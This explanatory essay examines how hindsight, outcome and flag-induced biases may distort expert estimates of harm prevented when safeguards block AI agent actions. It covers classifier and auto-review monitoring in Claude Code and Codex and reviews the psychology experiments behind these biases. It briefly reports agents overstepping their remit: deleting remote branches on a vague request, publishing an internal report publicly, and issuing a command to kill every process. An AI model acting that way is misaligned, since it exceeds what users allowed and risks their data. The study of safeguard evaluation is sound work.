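# Hindsight, outcome and flag-induced bias when experts judge stopped actions

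## What a reviewer of a stopped action has to judge

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands, edit files and send requests over a network. Developers increasingly let agents work for long stretches without a person approving each step, and they place a safeguard between the agent and the computer. The safeguard is a rule, a classifier or a second model that checks an action and can stop it before it takes effect. A flag is the safeguard's signal that an action looks dangerous. A stopped action is one that a safeguard blocked, so its consequences never occurred.

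Anyone who wants to know how much harm a safeguard prevents has to deal with those missing consequences. One way is to have an expert in the kind of system involved act as a reviewer, looking at each stopped action afterwards and estimating its counterfactual harm, the harm that would have followed if the action had gone ahead. A company can add up the estimates and report the total as harm prevented.

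A reviewer usually knows more than the facts of the attempt. They may know how things turned out, that nothing bad happened, or that a safeguard raised a flag. Psychologists and medical researchers have run many experiments on how such knowledge shifts judgment. Nobody appears to have published one on reviewers of blocked agent actions, so most of the evidence comes from students, doctors, radiologists and online moderators, and it may not fully apply to these reviewers.

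### A blocked deletion

Suppose a small company asks an agent to free disk space on a server that is nearly full. The agent lists the largest directories, finds a 400-gigabyte one called `exports_old`, and issues a command to delete it. The directory may hold old copies of files that the company also keeps elsewhere, or it may hold live data that a billing program reads every night, under an outdated name. The safeguard blocks the command, giving as its reason that the deletion is irreversible and the user never named this directory. The agent then clears some temporary files, and the server has room again.

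The case is invented, but real ones look much like it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes the safeguard that the AI developer built for its coding agent, Claude Code. In one example, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a body of code). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, built a search pattern and issued a delete command. Anthropic explains that the safeguard would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

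To judge the deletion of `exports_old`, a reviewer has to estimate whether the command would have run to completion, whether it would have destroyed anything somebody needed, whether the company could have restored the files from a backup, and what the loss would have cost if not. Suppose the command would certainly have worked, the chance that the data were live is 30%, and the chance that no usable backup existed is 50%. The probability of a permanent loss is then 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%. If rebuilding the billing records would cost €40,000, the expected harm is €6,000, plus a little for the chance that the backup works but somebody spends a day restoring the files.

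Even the step about whether the command would have run can matter. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test of a new monitoring system that replayed situations in which one of the company's models had misbehaved. The system missed some misaligned actions, all of which OpenAI reports were of low severity. One was a command that would have ended every process the agent had permission to end on its machine, but it timed out and never ran. No safeguard stopped it, but rating it poses the same problem as rating a stopped action. OpenAI does not explain whether the low rating describes what happened or what the command would have done.

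A reviewer can resolve some of the uncertainty by investigating. Opening `exports_old` and checking which programs read from it would settle whether the data were live. In other cases, investigation can't resolve the uncertainty. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) lists three incidents that the safeguard prevented inside the company. In one, the agent tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after failing to upload it to an internal drive. The harm would have depended partly on whether an outsider found the report before someone took it down, which no later inspection can reveal.

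The company also has to tell the reviewer which question to answer: "Would this deletion have destroyed live data?" or "Was it dangerous to attempt this deletion?" Whatever the reviewer finds out later is fair evidence for the first question, but the second depends on what anyone could have known at the time of the attempt. If `exports_old` turns out to contain only stale copies, the deletion would have done no harm, but trying it without checking was still reckless. If the company's review form asks only whether the block was "correct", each reviewer has to choose which question to answer.

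### From single judgments to a total

If a reviewer assigns the $i$-th stopped action a probability of harm $p_i$ and a severity $s_i$, the harm prevented over $n$ stopped actions is

$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \, s_i .$$

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 defines expected damages the same way, as the probability of each harm times its severity, summed over all harms. Anthropic says it sometimes estimates this roughly and sometimes reasons informally. Severity has to be measured in a unit that can be added, such as money or hours of lost work. A rating from 0 to 10 works only if a harm rated 10 is twice as bad as one rated 5.

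Studies of hospital pharmacists' interventions estimate how likely an adverse drug event would have been if the pharmacist had not corrected the prescription before it harmed the patient. The scale they use goes back to Nesbit and colleagues and allows five values: 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6. *A cost–benefit analysis of hospital-wide medication reviews* (2021) multiplied each score by €1,098.88, its estimate of the cost of one adverse drug event, so a reviewer who moves a single case from "low" (0.1) to "medium" (0.4) raises its contribution from about €110 to about €440. In *Cost-outcome description of clinical pharmacist interventions in a university teaching hospital* (2014), the study's primary author assigned the scores, and the cases were included because a pharmacist had intervened.

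The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), discusses a similar sum in a later Anthropic report. He grants that it is true by definition but objects that he does not know how to calculate or use it. That objection is hard to dispute for catastrophic risk, which was his subject. It is weaker for a blocked deletion, because a reviewer can often inspect the directory, but someone still has to estimate the probabilities.

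The same judgments also give the safeguard's precision, the share of flagged actions that would have caused harm. If reviewers answer yes or no, precision is the share of flagged actions that get a yes; if they give probabilities, it is the average probability. A company needs this figure to decide whether a safeguard is too strict. Precision differs from recall, the share of dangerous actions that the safeguard catches, and from the false positive rate, the share of harmless actions that it blocks. Developers can measure recall on staged attacks whose danger they know in advance, but to measure precision in real use, someone has to judge real stopped actions.

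Both figures tolerate careless reviewers better than biased ones. Write the reviewer's estimate as $\hat p_i = p_i + b + e_i$, where $e_i$ is a random error that is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and $b$ is an error in the same direction on every case. The error in the average is then

$$b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i ,$$

and only the second term shrinks as the number of cases grows.

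If a safeguard stops 500 actions, and 20% of them would have caused €10,000 of harm each, its precision is 20% and it has prevented €1 million of harm. Independent random errors in the reviewers' probabilities, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, would typically put the precision estimate off by about one point and the harm estimate off by about €45,000. If the reviewers instead put every probability ten points too high, they would estimate precision at 30% and harm prevented at €1.5 million. Reviewing 5,000 actions instead of 500 would reduce the random error in precision to about a third of a point, but the ten-point bias would remain and the overestimate of harm prevented would grow to €5 million. Adding more reviewers does not help either if they all have the same information.

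There is good reason to worry about errors shared across stopped actions, because a safeguard flagged every one of them and none did the harm that the flag warned of. Knowing about the flag might push reviewers' estimates up across the whole set, and knowing that nothing happened might push them down. The two effects could partly cancel, but they may not be similar in size.

### What the reviewer may know

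When the agent tried to delete `exports_old`, the available facts were the directory's name and size, the dates on its files and the wording of the user's request. A reviewer can misread these facts, but knowing them does not cause hindsight, outcome or flag-induced bias.

Facts discovered later, such as that the billing program read from the directory every night, can produce hindsight bias, the impression that the danger was more probable or easier to foresee than it was. The aftermath of the block, in which the server got its space back and no data went missing, can produce outcome bias, here a milder rating of the agent's decision because things turned out well. The flag and the safeguard's stated reason can produce flag-induced bias, a rating of the deletion as more dangerous than the evidence supports because a safeguard flagged it.

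Showing a reviewer only the facts available at the time would also leave out useful evidence. The discovery about the billing program nearly settles whether the deletion would have destroyed live data, and a flag from a safeguard that is usually right is some evidence of danger. It is difficult to give each item the right weight for the question asked.

### How developers review blocked actions now

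When an agent attempts an action, a model usually decides whether to allow it. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve a command. When the classifier blocks a command, the agent receives the reason. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a separate agent approves or denies the action and returns a rationale. After a denial, the main agent must find a materially safer path or ask the user, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation.

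*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of internal use at OpenAI. Out of 10,000 actions, 720 went to a separate agent for review, which denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Anyone who later read the logs of those four would find a block followed by a job that continued without trouble. The paper does not describe anyone reviewing the seven denials to judge whether the actions would have done harm.

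Where developers do describe a later review, the reviewer generally knows about the flag. The monitor in OpenAI's work on long-running models can pause a session and alert the user, who then decides whether it was a false alarm. The user therefore knows about the alarm, and probably also wants the work to continue. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a longer process for alerts about unusual behaviour by Codex on company machines. An AI triage agent reads the original request, Codex's tool activity, the approval decisions, the results and any network block, and passes its analysis to the security team. The team therefore learns about the alert, any block and what happened afterwards together with the triage agent's opinion.

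Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of Claude Code on a larger scale and after the fact, so this monitoring produces more flagged actions than stopped ones. The February 2026 *Risk Report* describes a supervising model that flags on the order of 10,000 cases a week, a second model that removes common kinds of false alarm, and a third that summarises the rest. One researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week, or roughly one transcript for every 500 initial flags. The researcher sees only cases that the first model has flagged as suspicious and the second has not removed as false alarms.

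In other cases the reviewer is a model. To compare auto mode with manual approval, Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety pipeline had already flagged, using two scales from 0 to 10. One scale measured the severity of harm, with 0 for a fully reversible change to a local file, 7 for damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. By this grading, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions contained a harmful action at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested. Anthropic does not disclose whether the grading model knew that the sessions had been flagged. If it did and graded the severity of every session a little too high, both percentages would be inflated, though the difference between them might remain.

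None of these documents gives a precision figure for real use. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a denial, and offers this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". The rate would be the same if every denial had been a false alarm. Anthropic also reports that auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, measured on 10,000 real commands from its employees, but doesn't explain who decided which blocked commands were harmless. In its test of real dangerous actions, the classifier missed 17% of only 52. Those actions came from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone or something had flagged it afterwards, so an earlier denial or flag helped determine which actions counted as dangerous.

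## Hindsight bias: a known result looks as if it had been likely

Once someone learns that a directory held live data, the danger of deleting it can seem to have been obvious from the start. In the experiments that established this hindsight bias, students judged how probable a result was, given the facts of the case. A reviewer answers nearly the same question, although the experiments used battles, riots and psychotherapy rather than software.

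### Fischhoff's three experiments

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a medical journal's reprint of his 1975 paper, describes three experiments with students at two Israeli universities. In Experiment 1, each student read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event and four possible outcomes. One passage was about the campaign the British began against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. It mentioned that the Gurkhas were brave fighters on ground that suited their raiding tactics, and that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". The possible outcomes were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one.

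Fischhoff assigned the students at random to five groups. The Before group read only the passage. Each of the other four groups also read a sentence reporting a different outcome as what had really happened, so three of the four reports were false. All the students then estimated the probability of each of the four outcomes based on the passage, with the total adding up to 100%, and rated how relevant each fact in the passage had been to the result.

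Students in the Before group gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. False reports had the same kind of effect. The Gurkhas did not win, but students who had read that they did gave a Gurkha victory 38.4%, compared with 21.3% in the Before group.

The rise for the British victory was the largest that Fischhoff found. He repeated the test with a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two cases from psychotherapy, and ran two of the four events with a second class, which gave 24 comparisons. In every one, students who had read that an outcome happened gave it a higher average probability than the Before group did, and the mean rise was 10.8 percentage points. Fischhoff also converted the averages to odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For the British victory the odds went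 from about 0.51 to 1.34, a factor of 2.6. The factor averaged 1.96 over all 24 outcomes, so students who had read that something happened gave it roughly double the odds. Only 2.1% of the students who had read a report gave the reported outcome 100%. Fischhoff named the effect creeping determinism, the tendency to see a reported outcome as having been relatively inevitable.

The students in Experiment 1 were free to use what they knew about the result. In Experiment 2 Fischhoff told 80 new students which outcome had occurred and asked them to answer as if they had not known. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 percentage points more likely than the Before groups had, which was not significantly less than the 10.8 points in Experiment 1. For a therapy client named George, the Before group gave one outcome a probability of 39.4%, while students trying to ignore a report of that outcome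 gave it 57.3%. The rise appeared in 13 of 16 comparisons. Students trying to ignore a reported British victory over the Gurkhas gave it 29.8%, compared with 29.4% from students who had not been told the outcome. Fischhoff saw no reason for the weak Gurkha results other than sampling error.

In Experiment 3, 94 students guessed how students at other universities, who had not known the outcome, had answered. In 14 of 16 comparisons, guessers who knew an outcome thought those students had given it a higher probability, by 8.7 points on average. A reviewer could make the same mistake when judging whether an agent, or the person who approved its action, should have foreseen the trouble.

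Warning people does not seem to help much either. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016) reports that the bias appears even when experimenters describe it and ask participants to avoid it. Fischhoff's own retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that warnings have no discernible effect. Bernstein and colleagues report that telling people the answer they received was wrong does remove the bias, but that doesn't help a reviewer who has learned something true.

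### Misremembered predictions, inevitability and foreseeability

"Hindsight bias" covers several effects that researchers used to treat as one. In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) distinguish misremembering what one predicted (memory distortion), believing that nothing else could have happened (inevitability), and believing that one could have foreseen the event (foreseeability).

Measuring memory distortion requires a record of what the person predicted beforehand. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked students before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union to estimate the probability of fifteen possible results of a trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and several months after the trip, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to reproduce their estimates, and then to mark which events they believed had happened.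 About three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. This tendency was more common after three to six months (84%) than after two weeks (67%).

Fischhoff and Beyth fitted a line relating students' original estimates to the estimates they typically remembered giving. By that line, students remembered an estimate of 20% as about 61% for events they believed had happened. For events they believed had not happened, they remembered 20% as about 20%, and 50% as about 39%.

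Inevitability is a belief about the world, in this case that the facts of 1814 pointed to a British victory. Foreseeability is a belief about a person's ability to predict, usually one's own. The parts of hindsight bias can change in opposite directions. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' memories of their expectations shifted towards the result by 7.2 points, but after learning the result they rated it 12.6 points less foreseeable and 8.5 points less inevitable than before.

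A reviewer of a stopped action has usually made no prediction to misremember. A reviewer influenced by inevitability would judge that deleting `exports_old` was bound to destroy live data. Foreseeability would lead the reviewer to think that the agent, or anyone reading the directory listing, should have known it would. Outcome bias differs from both because it concerns the quality of a decision rather than the probability of a result.

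### How a known result changes which facts seem relevant

Fischhoff's relevance ratings suggest that people who know an outcome give more weight to facts that fit it and less to facts that don't, which makes the outcome look more probable. Students rated, on a seven-point scale, the relevance of the fact that the British officers learned caution late. One class that was not told the outcome rated it 4.28. Students told that the British won rated it 5.78, and students told that the Gurkhas won rated it 4.11.

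Fischhoff proposed that people immediately absorb the result into what they know about the event and make a coherent whole of it. In his account, this takes so little effort that they don't notice it, which would explain why the students in Experiment 2 could not undo it. Alternatively, he suggested, people may reason backwards from the result, like someone solving a maze from the exit, and so never consider the paths that led elsewhere. Or they may start at 100%, look for reasons to lower their estimate, and stop too soon.

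Roese and Vohs describe a similar process and call the more deliberate part of it sensemaking. People look for a causal story, and a result with a simple causal explanation produces more hindsight bias than an ambiguous one. A surprising result can also produce a strong bias, but only if people find an explanation for it. Roese and Vohs also mention an experiment by Louie (2005) in which people who learned that a company's stock had risen or fallen thought mostly of things that fit the change.

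In an experiment by Yopchick and Kim (2012), which Bernstein and colleagues summarise, hindsight bias depended more on a causal fact given with the result than on the result itself. Participants read about an invented battle between the Hutu and the Tutsi. Some also learned who had won, together with one more fact, and everyone estimated the chances from the viewpoint of someone who did not know the winner. The usual bias appeared when the extra fact helped explain the result (the winning Hutu had better troop discipline), but not when it was irrelevant (the Hutu had started by marching west). When the Tutsi had won despite the Hutu's better discipline, the bias reversed, and participants thought that a naive person would have favoured the loser.

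These accounts overlap. In *Hindsight Bias*, an overview of the field, Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007) conclude that no single theory explains all forms of the bias, probably because several processes produce it.

### How large the effect is

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham's 1991 meta-analysis, *The hindsight bias*, combined the results of 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17, which they called small. They estimated that the bias might lead anywhere from 0% to a maximum of 7–27% of people to make a different decision, depending on how familiar the task was and what kind of outcome information people received.

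Later, Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 252 effects from 95 studies and found a standardised difference, *d*, of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42). *d* is the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. If the estimates in both groups follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.39 means that a random person who knows the result will give it a higher probability than a random person who doesn't about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The earlier meta-analysis found a similar effect, since its correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.35 when the groups are of equal size.

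Guilbault and colleagues also found that the bias was no smaller in studies where experimenters tried to reduce it. It was larger for general-knowledge questions than for real events or case histories, and larger for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones. A blocked deletion resembles a case history with a bad outcome, so going by those averages, the bias should be weaker there than in a quiz.

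Two recent attempts to repeat Experiment 2 disagree. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, ran what they call a very close replication with 890 people. They found a *d* of 0.60, according to *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in the replication atlas kept by FORRT, a group that promotes open research. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran a preregistered replication, with the plan publicly fixed in advance, on 431 people in Brazil. They found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who did not. An exploratory analysis combining all the comparisons gave a *d* of 0.12. The interval they print, 0.07 to 0.37, is not centred on 0.12, so one of the numbers may be a misprint.

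FORRT lists another failed replication, by Pinto (2024), but describes the result in nearly the same words as the Brazilian study, so the two may describe the same sample. In a 2026 paper that Rubin quotes in his newsletter on research methods, Blank and colleagues found no link between preregistration and hindsight bias. They concluded that the generality of hindsight bias "has been overestimated".

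Overall, hindsight bias is usually present but modest, and it can fail to appear in a sample of several hundred people. It would therefore be unwise to correct a company's harm figures by subtracting a standard ten points for it.

### When a higher estimate is justified

Somebody who hears of a Gurkha victory has learned something about wars of that kind and may be right to raise their estimate of how likely the victory was. Fischhoff conceded this in 1975, using the example of a judge who has already met four struggles indistinguishable from this one, two of which the Gurkhas won. On hearing of another Gurkha victory, the judge may properly raise the estimate above 50%. Fischhoff and Beyth made the same point with an urn that contains red and blue balls in an unknown proportion. If the first four draws give two of each colour and the fifth ball is blue, the estimated probability of drawing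 blue should rise above 50%.

How far above depends on how much one knew. If every proportion of blue balls seemed equally likely at the start, then after $k$ blue balls in $n$ draws the probability that the next ball is blue is

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2} .$$

After two blue balls in four draws, the estimated chance that the next ball is blue is 3/6, or 50%. A fifth draw that is also blue raises it to 4/7, or about 57%. For someone who had seen no draws, a single blue ball would raise it from 1/2 to 2/3, doubling the odds from 1 to 2. The average shift in Experiment 1 was about that large, among students who knew almost nothing about the events, so the doubling can't show by itself that they reasoned badly.

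In his reply, Fischhoff admitted that nobody can establish the right probability for a unique event, and he appealed to historians who had noticed that the past comes to look inevitable. The stronger part of his reply is in Experiments 2 and 3, which do have a standard of correctness. The students had to reproduce the answers of people who did not know the outcome, and Fischhoff had collected such answers from the Before group. That group did not have whatever information the students had gained from the result.

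In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that it can be reasonable to raise an estimate of a past probability after learning the outcome. He gives the example of a juror who must decide how probable a derailment was on a dangerous stretch of track, given the evidence available at the time. She may have weighed that evidence badly, and learning that a train did derail there gives her some reason to think that if she made a mistake, her estimate was too low. She can therefore raise it without confusing what she knows now with what people knew then. A forum post, *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, also defends the shift in remembered predictions. One reader objected that it is an error to give today's estimate when asked for yesterday's.

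Hedden's argument has some force against Experiments 2 and 3, because Fischhoff used false reports. Events that happen tend to be ones that informed people thought fairly likely, so a student who believed the report had some reason to guess that others had rated that outcome highly. But Fischhoff gave each of the four outcomes, true or not, to groups of similar size, so the guesses were bound to be too high on average.

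The Nixon study does not have this weakness. The events were real, and Fischhoff and Beyth compared each person's remembered estimate with the one that person had written down. People who judged their own forecasting skill accurately would remember some estimates as higher than they were and others as lower, and over many events these errors would roughly cancel. Instead, most of the students erred towards what they believed had happened.

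Gerken (2024), in *Assessing the Evidence for Outcome Bias and Hindsight Bias*, replies to Hedden that psychologists already recognise his points, often design their studies to account for them, and still have ample evidence of bias. That seems right for the memory studies. When an event can't be repeated and nobody recorded an estimate in advance, it is much harder to show that a particular person raised their estimate of its likelihood too much after learning the outcome.

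Roese and Vohs suggest a practical rule. Knowledge gained afterwards is appropriate for deciding what to do now or next, but it may mislead when used to assess someone who could not have had it. Many legal systems similarly judge defendants by what they could reasonably have known when they acted. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, partly disagrees, arguing that bad outcomes can be a sign of bad decisions and that courts should work out how much weight they deserve. Roese and Vohs's rule suits the reviewer of `exports_old`, because finding the billing program is at most weak evidence of how dangerous the command looked when the agent issued it.

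### Facts found later about a stopped action

In the experiments so far, people mostly learned that something had happened. A reviewer of a stopped action knows that the harm did not happen, and also knows why. Learning that a command was blocked gives the reviewer almost no evidence about what it would have done, whereas learning that the Gurkhas lost is some evidence about their chances. The closest result is again from the Nixon study. For events they believed had not happened, only 57% of students remembered giving lower probabilities than they actually had, which is not distinguishable from chance. This suggests that hindsight bias alone would lower a reviewer's estimate of the risk only slightly.

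Hindsight bias is more likely to arise when the reviewer investigates. Suppose the reviewer opens `exports_old`, finds that the billing program reads from it every night, and then has to judge how risky the attempt was. The data were already live when the agent issued its command, although nobody had checked, so the discovery is more like learning the answer to a quiz question than learning how a battle ended. Bernstein and colleagues give the example of someone who would have guessed that a piano has 50 keys, learns that it has 88, and then says they would have guessed 80. Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects for general-knowledge questions like this one than for other types.

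If the available facts supported a 30% chance that the data were live, and learning that they were live doubled the odds, as in Experiment 1, the reviewer would report that the agent had faced a 46% chance. The agent's attempt would then look more reckless than it was. This figure extrapolates from results from students, since nobody appears to have measured the shift in people who review agents' actions.

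Hindsight bias would affect the count of harms prevented less directly. When a reviewer can investigate a case, the probability of live data goes close to 0 or 1, so hindsight can distort it little. But many cases can't be checked this way, and the reviewer has to judge them from experience with the others. Fischhoff warned that people who underestimate how much the past surprised them test their rules of thumb weakly and find little reason to change them. A reviewer who remembers the danger in `exports_old` as obvious may trust their ability to judge directories by name too much, and assign high probabilities of live data to similar deletions that nobody can inspect.

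Hindsight could also bias reviewers against a block. If a safeguard's precision is 20%, four in five investigations would turn up something harmless, and the reviewer might come to see such blocks as obviously unnecessary. The asymmetry in the Nixon study suggests that an alarming discovery would distort judgment more than a harmless one, but alarming discoveries would be rarer.

Little research directly examines experts who estimate what would have happened. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025), a paper on how organisations should decide whether to deploy AI, considers asking clinicians for counterfactual probabilities, such as how often an image-reading system would be right where they would be wrong. It predicts that hindsight bias will distort their judgments of individual past cases. This prediction is reasonable, but the paper bases it on earlier research and does not test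 it.

### Explaining or imagining the harm

A reviewer may also imagine the result. A review form is likely to ask for a description of the harm, and a conscientious reviewer will write something like "the deletion would have removed the data behind the nightly billing run, and the company would have spent weeks rebuilding its records." None of this happened, but the reviewer now has an outcome and a causal story that leads to it, and Roese and Vohs report that hindsight bias is greater when the story is better.

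*Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) summarises experiments on how explaining a result affects people's judgement of it. Anderson and colleagues (1980) had people explain data suggesting either that risk-taking makes better firefighters or that it makes worse ones. The participants went on believing the conclusion they had explained, even after the experimenters told them the data were fake. Wong (1995) gave people the results of twelve studies of teaching, some real and some reversed, and found that a result seemed more obvious when it came with an explanation. Maguire and colleagues (2011) found that participants who received a plausible explanation for a surprising event were less surprised by it than participants who had to think of their own. This last finding may matter more for reviewers who read other people's reports.

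Imagining a different outcome can reduce hindsight bias. Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) described experiments to people and told some of them the results. Those who knew the results found them less surprising, and thought them more likely to recur, than people who considered the same results only as possibilities. Explaining how the experiment could have come out the opposite way reduced the bias but did not remove it. Chen and colleagues repeated the basic comparison with 608 people and found an effect of *d* = 0.40 (FORRT, *On the psychology of experimental surprises*).

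Hindsight bias also depends on how easily people can think of other outcomes. Sanna and colleagues (2002) used the Gurkha war again and asked people for thoughts about an ending other than the reported one. Those who had to give two thoughts judged that ending more likely. Those who had to give ten judged it less likely, presumably because they struggled to find ten and took this as a sign that the ending was implausible. A reviewer who can easily picture one clear way for the command to lead to the loss may likewise judge the loss more likely.

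Munnich and colleagues then ran their own preregistered test and found little of this. They gave 112 online workers, and later 166 psychology students, short descriptions of four studies. Some participants learned the result and explained it themselves, others received the result with an explanation, and a comparison group explained why the study might have come out that way without learning whether it had. Everybody then explained the opposite result. Knowing the actual result did not reliably change how hard participants found this, and there were only scattered differences in how surprising or repeatable they thought the findings were.

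Munnich and colleagues suspect that explaining the opposite result had corrected the bias before they could measure it. Another possible reason is that their comparison group also explained a result, though one that nobody had confirmed. If explaining a result makes it seem likelier, the design could show only the added effect of being certain of that result. A reviewer of a stopped action is in the position of that comparison group, because the reviewer also explains an unconfirmed result. Anderson's firefighter experiment is more relevant to the reviewer's position, since its participants kept their beliefs after learning that the data behind them were not real. However, those participants explained data that they at first took to be real, whereas the reviewer describes a loss that they know never occurred.

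*I knew it all along*, a dissertation on hindsight bias in texts such as articles, found that more biased writers produce more distorted accounts, and that reading such an account can increase the reader's own bias. OpenAI's security team receives a triage agent's analysis with each alert, so the people who judge the case may read an account of the harm before they judge it. A company could measure this effect in its own reviews by having a random half of its reviewers estimate the probability of harm before they read or write any description of it, and the other half afterwards.

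## Outcome bias: the same decision rated by its result

A reviewer shows outcome bias when the result of a decision affects their rating of it, even if they estimate the probability of that result without hindsight bias. Suppose a reviewer concludes that the facts available to the agent gave a 30% chance that `exports_old` held live data. The reviewer then discovers the billing program, still reports 30%, and calls the attempt reckless. If the directory had held stale copies, the same reviewer would also have reported 30% but called the attempt slightly careless. The ratings differ even though the agent issued the same command on the same facts.

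Conversely, hindsight bias can change the estimate without changing the rating. Another reviewer raises the estimate from 30% to 46% after finding the billing program, but works for a company whose rules forbid agents to delete any directory the user has not named. This reviewer marks the attempt as a violation regardless of what the directory held.

The total for harm prevented does not include the quality of the agent's decision. Outcome bias enters the total when the review form asks whether the attempt was dangerous or the block was correct, and the company counts the answers as harms prevented. The bias can also affect the company's later decisions, such as whether to give the agent more freedom or loosen the safeguard.

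### Experiments with operations, gambles and cards

Using a result to judge a decision is sometimes reasonable, and an experiment on outcome bias has to exclude those cases. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) distinguish what only the decision maker knew, what only the judge knows, and what both know. If the decision maker knew something the judge doesn't, the result may be a clue to it. They therefore gave participants the relevant probabilities and told them, in several ways, that the decision maker had known nothing more, so the result was the only thing participants knew that the decision maker had not.

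In the first of five experiments, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). One case involved a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated his physician's decision to operate 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in success or failure, the average gap was 0.70 points.

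The students rated the successful version higher in 44% of the comparisons, the failed version higher in 9%, and both the same in the rest. Every student saw both versions, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller. The researchers asked the last eight students whether the result should count. Seven said no, but their ratings showed the bias anyway. Four of the eight thought they had ignored the results, but all four had rated successes higher on average.

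Medical cases leave some doubt about whether the stated odds are complete, so in the third experiment 40 participants rated gambles on a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice of the gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

The same experiment tested the effect of results that never happened. When the man took the certain $200, he also found out what the gamble would have paid. Participants rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300. Over four such pairs, the average gap was about 5 points, roughly half the gap between gambles that people actually won and those they lost.

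Blocking a deletion is like taking the $200, and a reviewer who investigates finds out what the gamble would have paid. Suppose `exports_old` turns out to hold stale copies. The reviewer should record that this block prevented no data loss, because that is true and the company needs it for the count. That doesn't mean the safeguard should have let the command through. Using the earlier figures, the deletion had a 15% chance of losing data worth €40,000, and blocking it took a few minutes of the company's time. A reviewer who calls the block a mistake because the files were stale makes the same error as the participants who thought less of taking the $200 when the gamble would have won.

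In the fourth experiment, 29 students also predicted each physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100, as if prospective patients would use the predictions. The instructions stated that the physician who decided never performed the operation. Among students who did not think the result should count, ratings averaged 3.4 points higher after good results. The difference was small, and there was none in 62% of comparisons, but chance had determined how every operation turned out, so the results were not evidence of the physician's competence.

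In the fifth experiment, 111 students in a class on decision making each imagined another student choosing a card from one of two decks. The participant and the other student would each get $20 if the card was red. Half the cards in one deck were red, and nobody knew the proportion in the other, the mystery deck. In some versions the other student drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the half-red deck. If every proportion seemed equally likely at the start, the formula for the urn in the previous section gives a 2/3 chance that the next card from the mystery deck is red after one red card, and 1/3 after one black card. Switching was therefore a poor choice after a win and a good one after a loss.

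The participants then said how willing they were to let this student make further choices for them. In the versions where the student won both times, 13 participants became more willing and 1 less. In the versions where the student lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 less, even though this student's second choice was better than the winning student's.

Baron and Hershey tested whether outcome bias arises because an outcome draws attention to the arguments that fit it. A death in surgery, for example, would make the 8% risk seem more important. In their second experiment, participants rated the importance of each argument for and against the decision. The outcome shifted these ratings when a physician chose the operation. When the patient chose it, or when the decision was about diagnostic tests, the outcome biased participants' verdicts but not their importance ratings, so attention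 can be only part of the explanation. People may also learn early that bad outcomes usually come from bad decisions, and apply this rule where it doesn't hold. Some participants treated luck as a personal trait, and one wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions."

### A larger replication

The first experiment had only twenty students, too few to measure the size of an effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it in a preregistered study of 692 online workers. They used only the heart operation, and each worker saw one version of it. When the physician had made the decision, workers rated it 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure (*d* = 1.10). When the patient had made it, the ratings were 1.76 and 0.90 (*d* = 0.77).

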